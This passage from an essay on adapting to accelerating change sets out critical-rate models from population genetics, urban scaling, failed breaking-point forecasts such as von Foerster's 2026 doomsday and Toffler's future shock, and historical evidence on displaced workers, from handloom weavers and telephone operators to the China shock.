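Here k is the speed at which the optimum moves, V_G is the genetic variation on which selection can act, and V_S describes the environment, with a larger value meaning that a given lag does less harm. So far, as with the hospital, doubling the speed doubles the lag.

But a lag also reduces the number of surviving young, and this cost rises with the square of the lag. Twice the speed therefore means four times the cost. When the cost uses up the population's whole capacity to grow, the population begins to shrink. If g is the growth rate that it would have with no lag, this happens at the critical rate:

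k_crit = V_G × √(2g ÷ V_S)

If the trait is measured in standard deviations, which describe how much individuals differ, and V_G is 0.3, V_S is 25 and g is 0.5, the critical rate is 0.06 standard deviations per generation. At half that rate, the population trails by 2.5 standard deviations and its growth rate falls modestly, from 0.5 to 0.375. At the critical rate, it trails by 5 standard deviations and stops growing. At 0.07, it shrinks by about a sixth every generation.

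As the population shrinks, it loses genetic variation, which lowers the critical rate further, so extinction usually follows quickly. The capture of institutions by political elites could reinforce itself in the same way.

The model also shows why continuing change is more dangerous than a single jump. After one sudden shift, a large population can shrink, adapt and recover. But when the optimum keeps moving, Kopp and Matuszewski explain, a population that has fallen too far behind never gets a chance to catch up. They add that an environment where small lags do little harm can be a "slippery slope", because selection is weak and the population falls far behind the optimum before it starts to evolve quickly. Institutions that aren't harmed by being slightly out of date might fall behind in the same way, though this is only an analogy.

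In *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) tested the theory on about 120,000 simulated populations, with characteristics taken from studies of wild populations. Only 5 per cent survived the full 240,000 generations of continuous change. The median population died out after 141 generations, or after 47 if losing half its members in one generation counted as extinction. They conclude that most species can sustain a rate of change of only about 2 to 4 per cent of a standard deviation per generation. Bürger and Lynch had suggested about 10 per cent, but allowed that it might be as low as 1 per cent.

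Pagel and colleagues also warn that a population can evolve steadily, and so appear to be keeping up, while falling further behind an optimum that nobody has measured. A regulator who issues more rules every year could be falling behind in the same way.

The strongest support for optimists in this research comes from plasticity, an individual's ability to change its behaviour without genetic change. Pagel and colleagues cite an estimate that great tits could keep up with warming of only 0.028°C a year by evolution alone, but with nearly 0.5°C a year if each bird also adjusts its laying date to the temperature. A capacity the birds already have thus raises the critical rate eighteenfold. Pagel and colleagues doubt that such large gains would hold in general, because they depend on the birds' adjustments closely matching what the new conditions require and on flexibility having few drawbacks.

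People are far more flexible than birds. They can plan for a change, copy a solution from abroad, and to some extent decide how fast their conditions change. The model includes none of this, so its numbers can't be applied to societies. Its method is more useful, since biologists can compare a population's actual lag with the critical lag at which it would stop replacing itself. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* applied this test to wild animals, but some of the necessary figures were unavailable for some of them. For a legal system or a health service, it is not even clear what unit to measure the lag in.

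### Cities that need innovations ever more often

In all these models the speed of change comes from outside. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) presents a model of cities in which growth speeds itself up, and the innovations that prevent a collapse also bring the next crisis closer.

They started from data comparing cities of different sizes. Many quantities follow the rule Y = Y₀N^β, where N is the population, Y₀ is a constant, and the exponent β shows how fast Y rises with population. For American patents β was 1.27, so a city twice as large had about 2.4 times as many. Serious crime had an exponent of 1.16 and total wages 1.12. Housing rose in exact proportion to population. Petrol stations had an exponent of 0.77, so larger cities had fewer per resident.

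An exponent above 1 is called superlinear, and it means that each resident produces more in a larger city. Suppose a city needs resources R a year to maintain each resident and E to add a new one. Whatever it has left after maintenance goes into growth:

dN/dt = (Y₀ ÷ E) × N^β − (R ÷ E) × N

If β is below 1, maintenance eventually uses up everything the city produces and the population levels off. If β equals 1, the city grows exponentially with a constant doubling time. If β is above 1, production per resident rises as the city grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

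The equation reaches infinity in a finite time because these intervals keep shrinking. If we ignore maintenance, set β = 1.2 and suppose the first doubling takes twenty years, each later doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take about 155 years in total. Yudkowsky's self-improving researchers and the 1960 formula for world population reach infinity by the same arithmetic, except that the researchers' doubling time halves at each step.

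No real city can grow like this, because resources run out first. In the equation, a superlinear city grows only while its population is above (R ÷ Y₀)^(1/(β−1)). Below that size it produces too little to maintain itself and shrinks. With β = 1.2 the exponent is 5, so if scarcity cuts Y₀ by 10 per cent, the threshold rises by 69 per cent, and a city that was well above it can suddenly be below it. Shrinking then lowers production per resident, which makes the city shrink further.

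Bettencourt and colleagues argue that a city can escape only through a major innovation or adaptation that resets the terms of the equation and starts a new cycle of growth. But the new cycle starts from a larger population, so its crisis comes sooner. The time available is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ N^(β−1). With β = 1.2, a city that has grown tenfold has 37 per cent less time before it needs the next innovation. If the first interval lasts fifty years and each later one is 37 per cent shorter, even an endless series of successful innovations would keep growth going for only about 135 years.

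Optimists can argue from the same data that the supply of new ideas grows much faster than the need for them. When a city's population doubles, it needs major innovations about 15 per cent more often if β is 1.2, and it produces 141 per cent more patents. But most patents are small improvements, and nobody knows how many of them add up to an innovation that could rescue a city.

The alternatives in the model are also starker than in reality. When β is above 1, the equation has no stable population, so a city can only grow or shrink, but many real cities have stayed about the same size for decades. If a society can stop growing without collapsing, it does not have to innovate ever faster.

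Bettencourt and colleagues tested the idea of cycles against New York's population growth. They found successively shorter periods of accelerating growth, separated by brief slowdowns, and their equation fitted these well with β = 1.09. The result is suggestive, but it comes from one city with a handful of cycles. It also doesn't show how quickly New York's institutions adapted, because it concerns population.

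Later work weakened the case for a finite-time break. In *The hypothesis of urban scaling*, Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013) acknowledge that most of the city data fit about as well with a logarithmic formula, which leads to very fast growth but never to infinity. They still prefer the original formula, partly because the logarithmic one implies that income and patents vanish in small towns. They also say that real cities grow in more complex ways than their equation describes. For anyone trying to keep up, the choice between the formulas hardly matters until very late, because growth accelerates under both.

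A more basic objection is that the exponents come from comparing large and small cities at a single time, while the growth equation requires exponents that describe how one city changes as it grows. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) argues that the comparison does not predict that change. For example, New York may have more patents per resident than a small town because it attracts inventors from small towns. If so, making every town larger would not produce the same gain.

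## Earlier forecasts of a breaking point

People have been predicting a breaking point for more than a century, and three of the forecasts are specific enough to test. The historian Henry Adams calculated that human thought might reach its limit in 1921. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students calculated that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Alvin Toffler expected the pace of change to overwhelm millions of ordinary people before the year 2000. None of this happened, but the forecasts failed for different reasons, not all of them reassuring.

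### Henry Adams and the mind that would have to jump

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, Henry Adams measured progress by the power that people got from coal. He estimated that this power had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase in total. Because engines in 1900 got three to four times as much power from each ton of coal as engines in 1840, the tonnage had risen only about 16- to 21-fold.

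Adams checked the ten-year doubling time against the horsepower of ocean steamers. In 1905 a passenger could cross the Atlantic on a ship of 30,000 horsepower. Halving that number every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought was about right.

A constant doubling time means a constant percentage growth rate, so to show that growth was accelerating, Adams also had to show that power had doubled more slowly in earlier centuries. He had no figures for this, but proposed a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century. He remarked that the choice hardly mattered once one admitted the acceleration, but the acceleration was what he needed to prove.

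He worried that science was becoming too hard to understand. He thought the average mind had given up by 1850 and could no longer follow the science of 1900. If the trend continued for another generation, it would require "a new social mind". But he did not predict that people would fail. He wrote that the mind had reacted successfully for thousands of years and that nothing yet proved it would stop, "but it would need to jump". He even imagined that an American in 2000 would control unlimited power and think in ways that were inconceivable in 1904.

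Power did not keep doubling every ten years. At that rate it would have grown about a thousandfold during the twentieth century, but the world's energy use grew roughly tenfold. Better engines and power stations made up only a small part of the difference. At the same rate, a large ship would have had some 30 million horsepower by 2005, but the biggest container ships then had about 100,000. Adams was closer to the truth about weapons, which he expected to double in force every decade. That would have made the bombs of 1945 about seventeen times as powerful as those of 1904, but the atomic bomb far exceeded this.

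Society also coped better than Adams expected, without any sudden leap in people's mental ability. About 6 per cent of American seventeen-year-olds finished high school in 1900, and more than three-quarters did by 1970. Knowledge also became more specialised. Adams asked whether a single educated person could still grasp the whole. That may well be impossible, but a power grid can run without anyone understanding all of it if one engineer understands the turbines, another understands the transformers, and the two can talk to each other.

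### The end of thought in 1921

Adams later tried to calculate a date. He wrote "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" in 1909, and his brother Brooks published it posthumously in a collection of his essays (Adams (1919), in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*). The essay borrows an idea from the physicist Willard Gibbs, who studied how substances such as water change between solid, liquid and gas. Adams treated human thought as a substance that also changes suddenly at critical points. He thought it had spent a very long time in a Religious Phase, then about 300 years in a Mechanical Phase that began around 1600 with Galileo and Descartes.

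Adams assumed that the length of each phase, in years, was the square root of the length of the one before. The Mechanical Phase had lasted 300 years, so the Religious Phase before it must have lasted 90,000. The Electric Phase would come next and last about seventeen and a half years, until 1917. The Ethereal Phase would then last about four years and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come in about 2025. Adams called the difference negligible because the last phase would be about the same length either way, even though the limit would come about a century later.

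A more basic mistake is that the calculation takes the square root of a length of time. The result depends on the unit, so the same rule gives a different date if one counts in months or decades.

| Unit | Mechanical Phase | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | Limit of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 3,600 | 60 (5 years) | 7.7 (8 months) | 1905 |
| Years | 300 | 17.3 | 4.2 | 1921 |
| Decades | 30 | 5.5 (55 years) | 2.3 (23 years) | 1978 |

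If Adams had counted in months instead of years, thought would have reached its limit more than three years before he finished the essay. His series also does not lead to a limit. Repeated square roots of 300 approach 1 but never fall below it, so new phases would keep arriving forever, about one a year. The series stops in 1921 only because Adams chose to end it with the Ethereal Phase, although the same essay lists two phases after it, space and "hyper-space".

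Adams was also vague about what would happen in 1921. Thought might settle into a long stationary period, or people might gain control of "cosmic forces", with consequences as surprising as water turning to steam. He described the exercise as guessing for amusement and left the real work to physicists, so it would be unfair to treat 1921 as a confident prediction. Still, the essay is a useful warning that a formula taken from physics can produce a precise date even when nobody has measured any of the quantities in it.

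### The day population would become infinite

Von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had much better data. In November 1960 they published a paper in *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of the world's population over the previous two thousand years and found that a simple formula fitted them well. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives its values:

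population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The expression in brackets is the number of years left until mid-November 2026. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time half the remaining time passes. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next three doublings would take about 33, 17 and 8 years.

The reasoning behind the formula is close to Crawford's view of progress. Most animal populations grow more slowly as they become crowded, because the animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his students argued that humans can communicate and form "coalitions" against nature, so a larger population solves more problems and can grow faster. They thought technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations and would keep doing so. In their doomsday, people would solve the problem of food so well that their descendants would be "squeezed to death"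 rather than starve.

The formula predicted world population well for thirty years. The table compares the formula's values for the start of each year with population figures from MakeMeChart's *World Population Growth*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

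Until the early 1990s the actual population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a piece in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) covers an October 2026 retrospective by the economist Javier Birchenall, who says the formula consistently beat conventional projections, which were too low in the 1960s and 1970s.

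By then, however, the acceleration had long since ended. According to *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026), the growth rate peaked in 1963 at just over 2 per cent a year and had fallen below 1 per cent by 2020. The formula required the rate to keep rising, from about 1.5 per cent in 1960 to 14 per cent in 2020. The real rate started above the formula's and did not fall below it until the mid-1970s, and the population itself did not drop below the curve until about 1993. For thirty years after the growth rate peaked, anyone who watched only the total would have thought the forecast was on course. The same could happen with a measure of technology. A total that matches a forecast is weak evidence that growth is still accelerating, so it is better to look at the growth rate directly.

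Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. *World Population (2024 and historical)* (2024), which reproduces United Nations data, gives an average of 5.07 births per woman in 1965 and 2.89 in 1995. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* attributes the fall to easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, and the growth of cities. The world had about 8.3 billion people in mid-2026, and the United Nations expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s (N-IUSSP's *World population, 1950-2100* (2025)).

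The paper had recommended halving the birth rate, and the rate did fall by almost exactly half. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says that the forecast failed because the world began to follow that advice. This makes the change sound more deliberate than it was. Some governments ran large birth-control programmes, a few of them coercive, but most couples who had two children instead of five were thinking about their own lives, so the decline was only loosely a response to overcrowding.

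### How literally to take the 1960 forecast

The exact date means little, because it was von Foerster's birthday and the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported within weeks that he did not believe the population would become infinite. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, adds that von Foerster had trained as a stage magician and never publicly explained whether the paper was a warning, a satire or a trick. The forecast was also conditional, since the subtitle says that population will approach infinity if it grows as it has in the past.

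The formula could not have held until doomsday. Demographers pointed out that a population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to have a baby, as The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts. The formula's doubling time falls to nine months in May 2025, eighteen months before doomsday, with a population of about 120 billion. This is a good argument against an infinite population, but it does not rule out a disaster, since 120 billion people would have been enough to cause one.

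The formula had fitted two thousand years of data but failed within a few decades, possibly because it had never described the whole period well. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) finds that hyperbolic growth began only around 1700, and the demographer Dalkhat Ediev puts the period of exceptionally good fit between 1600 and the middle of the twentieth century (Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*). If so, the supposed law of history held for only three or four centuries. Birchenall gives a similar explanation, that the mathematics was sound but von Foerster mistook the conditions of his own time for permanent ones. He notes that someone in 200 BCE who extended the trends since the beginning of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Long-run trends can also lead to forecasts that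 are too low, since the growth rate has jumped upwards in the past.

Some researchers still predicted a singularity but changed the date. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted population and economic data to a break in 2052, give or take ten years. They acknowledged that population growth had already peaked, but took the slowdown as a sign that the transition to a new regime had begun. This makes their forecast very hard to refute, because even the end of the acceleration it is based on does not count against it.

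A related forecast failed for a different reason. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s whatever anyone did. Throughout those decades the world had more people than von Foerster's formula implied. But farmers roughly doubled the grain they got from each hectare between the early 1960s and the early 1990s, and famines killed millions of people rather than hundreds of millions. The pressure Ehrlich feared came when he expected it and people coped, so his failed forecast is much better evidence for Crawford's view than von Foerster's is.

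### Future shock

Toffler's forecast concerned individual minds. He coined the phrase "future shock" in a 1965 essay in *Horizon* magazine and developed the idea in his 1970 bestseller, *Future Shock*. He modelled it on culture shock, the confusion of a traveller who no longer knows what a gesture means or how to buy a bus ticket. A traveller can escape by going home, but people whose own society is changing cannot. Toffler thought each person had a limited, biologically based capacity to adapt, and that too much change in too short a time would lead to exhaustion, poor decisions and illness.

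He supported this partly with accounts of soldiers who became dazed and apathetic after long periods of combat, and of people wandering about after disasters. These accounts show that humans have limits. But soldiers in combat are in danger, short of sleep and grieving for friends, so their collapse is weak evidence of how office workers cope with a new computer.

Toffler's best evidence came from the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe. In 1967 they published a list of 43 life events and asked 394 people to rate how much readjustment each one required. Marriage was the reference point, set at 50. The death of a spouse scored 100, divorce 73, moving house 20 and Christmas 12. Adding up the scores for a person's recent events gives a total in "life change units". The scale counts welcome events as well as unwelcome ones, which fit Toffler's view that change itself was the strain.

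Rahe then tested whether the totals could predict illness. He and his colleagues gave a questionnaire on recent life events to the crews of three American navy cruisers before they sailed, and checked the ships' medical records after a cruise of six to eight months. The design was good because the 2,664 men reported their life changes before they fell ill, so illness at sea could not distort their memories, and because they all ate the same food and saw the same doctors. Men with more life changes fell ill more often, but the correlation was only 0.118, which means life changes accounted for about 1.4 per cent of the differences in illness. The link was probably real, but it was far too weak to suggest that change was pushing large numbers of people past a limit.

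Later research weakened the argument further. A 1976 review in *Science* by Judith Rabkin and Elmer Struening found that correlations between life events and illness were usually below 0.30, which means that life events accounted for at most 9 per cent of the variation in illness. The review also questioned how reliably people remember such events. Some items on the list, such as changes in sleeping habits, may be early symptoms of illness rather than causes. Most damagingly for Toffler, Amiram Vinokur and Melvin Selzer found in 1975 that distress was associated with undesirable events and hardly at all with desirable ones. If so, loss and trouble cause much more distress than the amount of change does.

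The events on the scale, such as bereavement, marriage and jail, are also much older than modern technology. To connect them with future shock, Toffler had to show that faster technology makes them more frequent. He did predict that Americans, whom he described as a new race of nomads, would form ever shorter attachments to places. About a fifth of them moved house each year in the 1960s, but by the early 2020s, according to the Census Bureau, fewer than a tenth did. On this measure, ordinary life in the United States became more settled as technology advanced.

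This does not prove that rapid change is harmless. A man who loses his job to a machine may well go through several events on the list within a year, including a fall in income, a move and perhaps a divorce. The research supports the claim that technological change harms people when it brings them losses, which is narrower than Toffler's claim.

### Whether life is getting faster

Newer evidence does show acceleration in what the public pays attention to. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (2019), Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, Sune Lehmann and two colleagues measured how long hashtags stayed among the fifty most popular on Twitter. The average fell from 17.5 hours in 2013 to 11.9 hours in 2016. They found similar patterns in cinema ticket sales, Google searches and a century of phrases from books, where topics gained and lost popularity faster and faster.

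In their model, people have a fixed amount of attention and are offered more and more material, so they use up each topic sooner and move on to the next. This explanation does not require people's minds to have changed. Someone who reads the news for half an hour a day may feel no busier than before, although the subjects change more often.

Faster turnover of public attention could still slow the response to a new danger. If a parliament needs two years to pass a law, the public may lose interest in the first month. But the researchers did not find the same acceleration in Wikipedia articles or scientific papers, which are closer to what experts use when they study a hazard. The acceleration may therefore affect experts' understanding of a problem less than the public's concern about it.

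The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa has the most developed theory of why people feel rushed. In *Social Acceleration*, published in German in 2005, he separates faster technology from faster social change and a faster pace of life. Rosa argues that faster technology, which should give people more free time, often leaves them with less because the number of things they do grows faster than the time saved on each. For example, a clerk who wrote ten letters a day at six minutes each spent an hour on them. If she now writes forty emails at three minutes each, she spends two hours. Rosa thinks modern societies cannot easily stop this, because their economies need constant growth to stay stable.

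Judy Wajcman, another sociologist, disputes how general this is. In *Pressed for Time* (2015) she points out that diaries of how people spend their days do not show that leisure has shrunk for everybody. The people who feel most harried tend to be single mothers and parents in couples where both work. Their problem has a lot to do with long working hours and who looks after the children, and new technology may even help by letting a parent arrange a school pick-up from work. Her criticism is convincing, because if technology simply sped up life, people who own the same phones should feel about equally rushed. Even so, employers and customers may expect quicker answers than they used to.

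### When technology stopped accelerating

These forecasts all assumed that change would keep speeding up. Technological change as a whole probably did not speed up for much of the period since Toffler's book, at least in the United States. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon used growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more workers and equipment cannot explain, as a rough measure of innovation. Total factor productivity grew barely a third as fast after 1970 as it had between 1920 and 1970, except during a burst of about ten years that began in the mid-1990s. Gordon argued that electricity, running water and the car had changed daily life more than computers did. Kitchens, for example, changed much more between 1900 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2015.

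Productivity figures miss much, including free online services, and they measure what the economy gains from technology, which can lag well behind invention. But a study of research itself supports the same conclusion. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues calculated that the productivity of American research halves every thirteen years. Thorstad's figure for the effort behind Moore's law comes from their work. By their account, the United States kept growing steadily only by employing more and more researchers.

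If American institutions managed well between 1970 and 2015, they may have been good at adapting, or they may have had less to adapt to than Toffler expected. They did face rapid change in computing, so the answer will differ between fields. But the absence of future shock does little to show that people can handle accelerating technology, because the acceleration Toffler expected mostly did not happen.

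Slower population growth helps explain the slowdown. In *1960*, the writer Scott Alexander (2019) argues that technology and population drove each other's growth, because more people meant more inventors and more inventions could support more people. When families became smaller after the 1960s, this loop broke and, in his phrase, the singularity "was cancelled". This explanation is probably too simple, since Bloom and colleagues found that the number of researchers kept growing much faster than the population. But a country cannot keep raising the share of its people who do research forever.

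Alexander also suggested that AI might restart the loop by turning money into researchers. This was speculation when he wrote it, but by late 2026 the first half of the loop had begun to work. AI systems do a substantial part of the programming and research at the companies that build them, and those companies can add more of this labour by buying computing power, without waiting twenty years for a new generation to grow up. But most firms had not yet noticed any gain, and Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI research was not yet speeding itself up enough to sustain the process. Gordon and Bloom therefore still describe well the decades they studied, but nearly all research in the economy they measured depended on human researchers.

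If the loop does restart, what slowed it in the twentieth century will not stop it. Population growth slowed because millions of couples chose to have fewer children. An AI company has no comparable reason to stop adding artificial researchers while each new one earns more than it costs. Growth would have to slow for other reasons, such as the price of chips and electricity, experiments that take a fixed time, or a decision to hold back.

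## What earlier waves of change did to workers

Altman is confident that people will adapt to AI, partly because workers moved into new jobs after the industrial revolution. Those workers' descendants became much richer. In a February speech, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve (2026) gave the usual version of this argument, that innovation brings broadly shared gains in the long run but may harm some workers in the short run. The length of the short run matters to someone whose trade disappears when she is forty.

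*The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), by the economic historians Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth, compares old fears about machines with what followed. English textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s. The economist David Ricardo first thought machinery would benefit everyone, but conceded in 1821 that it could harm workers. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment" on the way to a fifteen-hour working week. The lasting mass unemployment that people feared never came. Wages eventually rose with productivity, but the paper adds that in the industrial revolution, by many estimates, they took longer than an average working life to do so.

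### Engels' pause

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named this long wait after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Over the full 120 years, output per worker grew about 2.8-fold and real wages about 2.5-fold, so workers eventually got most of the gain. But the average real wage did not rise at all between 1800 and 1830, so a man who worked through those years would have seen almost none of that gain.

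Allen thinks the new technology itself led to the pause in wage growth. In his account, machines and factories increased the demand for capital, which raised profits. Factory owners saved much of their profits and invested them in more machines and factories. It took several decades to build up enough capital for wages to rise as fast as output. Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the tariffs that kept bread expensive until 1846. If they are right, machines had less to do with the pause.

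Historians also disagree about the size of the gap, because they have to reconstruct average wages and national output, which nobody recorded at the time. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated the gap with newer data and listed the main alternative estimates.

| Estimate for 1780 to 1840 | Rise in output per worker | Rise in real wages |
|---|---|---|
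| Allen | 46% | 12% |
| Crafts, with newer output data and Allen's own price index | 38% | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | | 35% |
| Clark | | 46.5% |

The last two estimates show hardly any pause. Allen rejects an earlier version of Gregory Clark's series, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the higher estimates. But even with the lower wage figures, Crafts finds a much smaller gap than Allen did. He also finds that workers' share of national income changed little. The price of British manufactures such as cotton cloth fell sharply, so wages kept up with the value of what workers produced. But workers spent much of their pay on food and other things that had not fallen in price as much.

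Crafts concludes that the early industrial revolution was mainly a time of slow growth, with output per worker rising by a little less than 0.4 per cent a year between 1770 and 1830. The population was also growing about three times as fast as before, which in earlier centuries would have cut real wages by about a quarter. If he is right, workers waited so long for higher wages partly because there was still little extra output to share. In that case, Engels' pause is good evidence that gains can take a long time to reach workers, but poor evidence of what happens when technology advances quickly.

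### The handloom weavers

Change was much faster in some trades. When spinning machines made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, weaving it by hand became profitable, and the number of handloom weavers in the cotton trade grew to roughly a quarter of a million by the 1820s. Power looms then took over the weaving. Britain had about 2,400 of them in 1813 and about 100,000 twenty years later. By 1850 only about 40,000 to 50,000 cotton handloom weavers remained.

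Handloom weavers' pay collapsed long before their numbers did. A weaver who earned around 20 shillings a week in the first years of the century might earn six or seven in the early 1830s. The power loom was one cause. Another was that plain weaving was easy to learn, so people with few other choices, many of them Irish immigrants, kept entering the trade as earnings fell, which pushed pay down further. Parliament held inquiries in the 1830s but refused to set a minimum wage. The royal commission that reported in 1841 offered the weavers little beyond advice to find other work and keep their children out of the trade.

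Many of their children did get factory jobs. So the next generation adapted, while many of the weavers themselves simply became poor.

### The telephone operators

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) measured this difference between generations far more precisely in *Answering the Call of Automation*. In 1920 a caller in most American cities still had to ask an operator to plug a wire into the right socket. About 4 per cent of young, white, American-born women with jobs were telephone operators, and because many stayed only briefly, perhaps one in seven of those born around 1900 did the job at some point. The telephone company AT&T then began installing dials and mechanical switches.

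The national switch to dial telephones was slow. By 1940 about 60 per cent of AT&T's telephones had dials, and the last ones got them in 1978. But in any one small city the change took a few minutes, when engineers cut the wires to the old switchboard. The timing was partly accidental, because AT&T's regional companies made their own decisions. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in 1939.

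That accident allowed Feigenbaum and Gross to compare similar places with and without the new machines. They found the dates of the switch in AT&T's archives and local newspapers, and studied 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. They also followed more than 27,000 operators from one census to the next, and compared them with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods. Women usually changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross traced them through family trees that genealogists had put online.

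Ten years later, women who had been operators in a city that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than they would otherwise have been. The gap looks small because most would have left the job by then anyway. Among those over 25, who were more likely to have made a career of it, the gap was 12 to 14 points, and they were also about 7 points less likely to have any job. The operators who were still working had moved into occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than they could otherwise have expected.

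Girls who reached working age after the switch did much better. The number of young operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent, but the share of young women with jobs did not measurably change. More of them became waitresses, and more became secretaries and typists, often in industries that had never employed any. Growth in these jobs made up for nearly nine-tenths of the lost operator jobs. The youngest mostly went into restaurants, which paid less.

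The result for the later generation is less certain than that for the operators. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that young women's employment rate rose by 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of more than 0.8 points either way. The lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66 points, so the estimate does not rule out an equally large fall in employment. The growth in secretarial and restaurant work makes such a fall unlikely. But employment did fall after the switch in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, so the young adapted well only where employers were hiring.

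### When retirement and new entrants are enough

An occupation can shrink painlessly if older workers retire and young people choose something else. The journalist Sarah O'Connor, in a column that the Peruvian newspaper Gestión published, gives the example of British farming and mining, which employed more than 14 per cent of the population in 1920 and almost 1 per cent in 2016. Their share halved about every 25 years on average, which is slow enough for retirement to have done most of the work. (The average hides some brutal episodes. About three-quarters of Britain's coal-mining jobs went in the 1980s alone.)

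Suppose 45,000 people work in an occupation, spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 65. A thousand of them retire each year. If machines remove a thousand jobs a year and employers stop hiring, nobody has to leave early, and the occupation disappears after 45 years. If machines remove jobs faster than that, some workers have to leave before they reach retirement age.

| Time until the jobs are gone | Workers who can stay until they retire | Workers who must leave early |
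|---|---|---|
| 45 years | 45,000 | 0 |
| 30 years | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| 15 years | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| 5 years | 5,000 | 40,000 |

These figures are for the best case, in which employers always keep the oldest workers. But when a factory closes, the oldest workers lose their jobs along with everyone else.

The table also shows that even slow change can be too fast for workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. If an occupation disappeared over twenty years, which would count as slow by their standards, more than half of its workers would still have to find other work in mid-career.

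Adjustment is easier because most people do not stay in one job for 45 years. According to AT&T's records, up to 40 per cent of its operators left each year. At that rate, if all operators were equally likely to leave, a company that stopped hiring permanent staff three years before switching to machines would lose 78 per cent of them without dismissing anyone. That is about the share AT&T expected the machines to replace in large cities, and it needed two or three years to prepare an exchange anyway. So retirement and new entrants can handle a change that takes longer than people usually stay in the job. But operators were not equally likely to leave, and the machines displaced those who had stayed longest, who also had the most to lose.

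Young people also need to notice that an occupation is declining and have better work available to them. The people who took up handloom weaving in the 1820s either didn't notice the decline or had no better choice.

### The China shock

Change came faster to American manufacturing towns after 1990, when China opened its economy to foreign trade. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 3.1 per cent in 1991 to 17.6 per cent in 2015. Economists had expected the harm to American workers to be small and widely shared, because people who lost factory jobs could move to other industries or towns.

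Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, tested this by comparing local areas whose industries faced a lot of new Chinese competition with areas whose industries faced little. American imports from China also depend on American demand, so they used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase that came from China. Import growth levelled off around 2010, so they could look for a recovery over the following nine years.

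"On the Persistence of the China Shock" found no recovery by 2019 in the share of adults with jobs in the parts of the United States most exposed to Chinese imports. Its central estimate is that Chinese competition lowered the share of working-age Americans with manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points between 2000 and 2019, more than half of the total fall. About 86 per cent of this loss became a fall in overall employment, because other industries in these areas replaced few of the lost jobs. Few people moved away, except immigrants and US-born adults aged 25 to 39. Government payments replaced only a small part of the lost income. The worst-hit areas tended to depend on a few industries and have few college graduates, which made it harder to attract new kinds of work.

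This method measures how much worse exposed areas did than other areas, but it cannot by itself show how many jobs the whole country lost, since other areas may have gained some. AEI's *You Autor Know* argues that people have widely misunderstood the research. Autor, Dorn and Hanson accept that the United States as a whole probably gained slightly from the trade, and they do not think their results justify tariffs. A small national gain can still leave particular towns with large losses.

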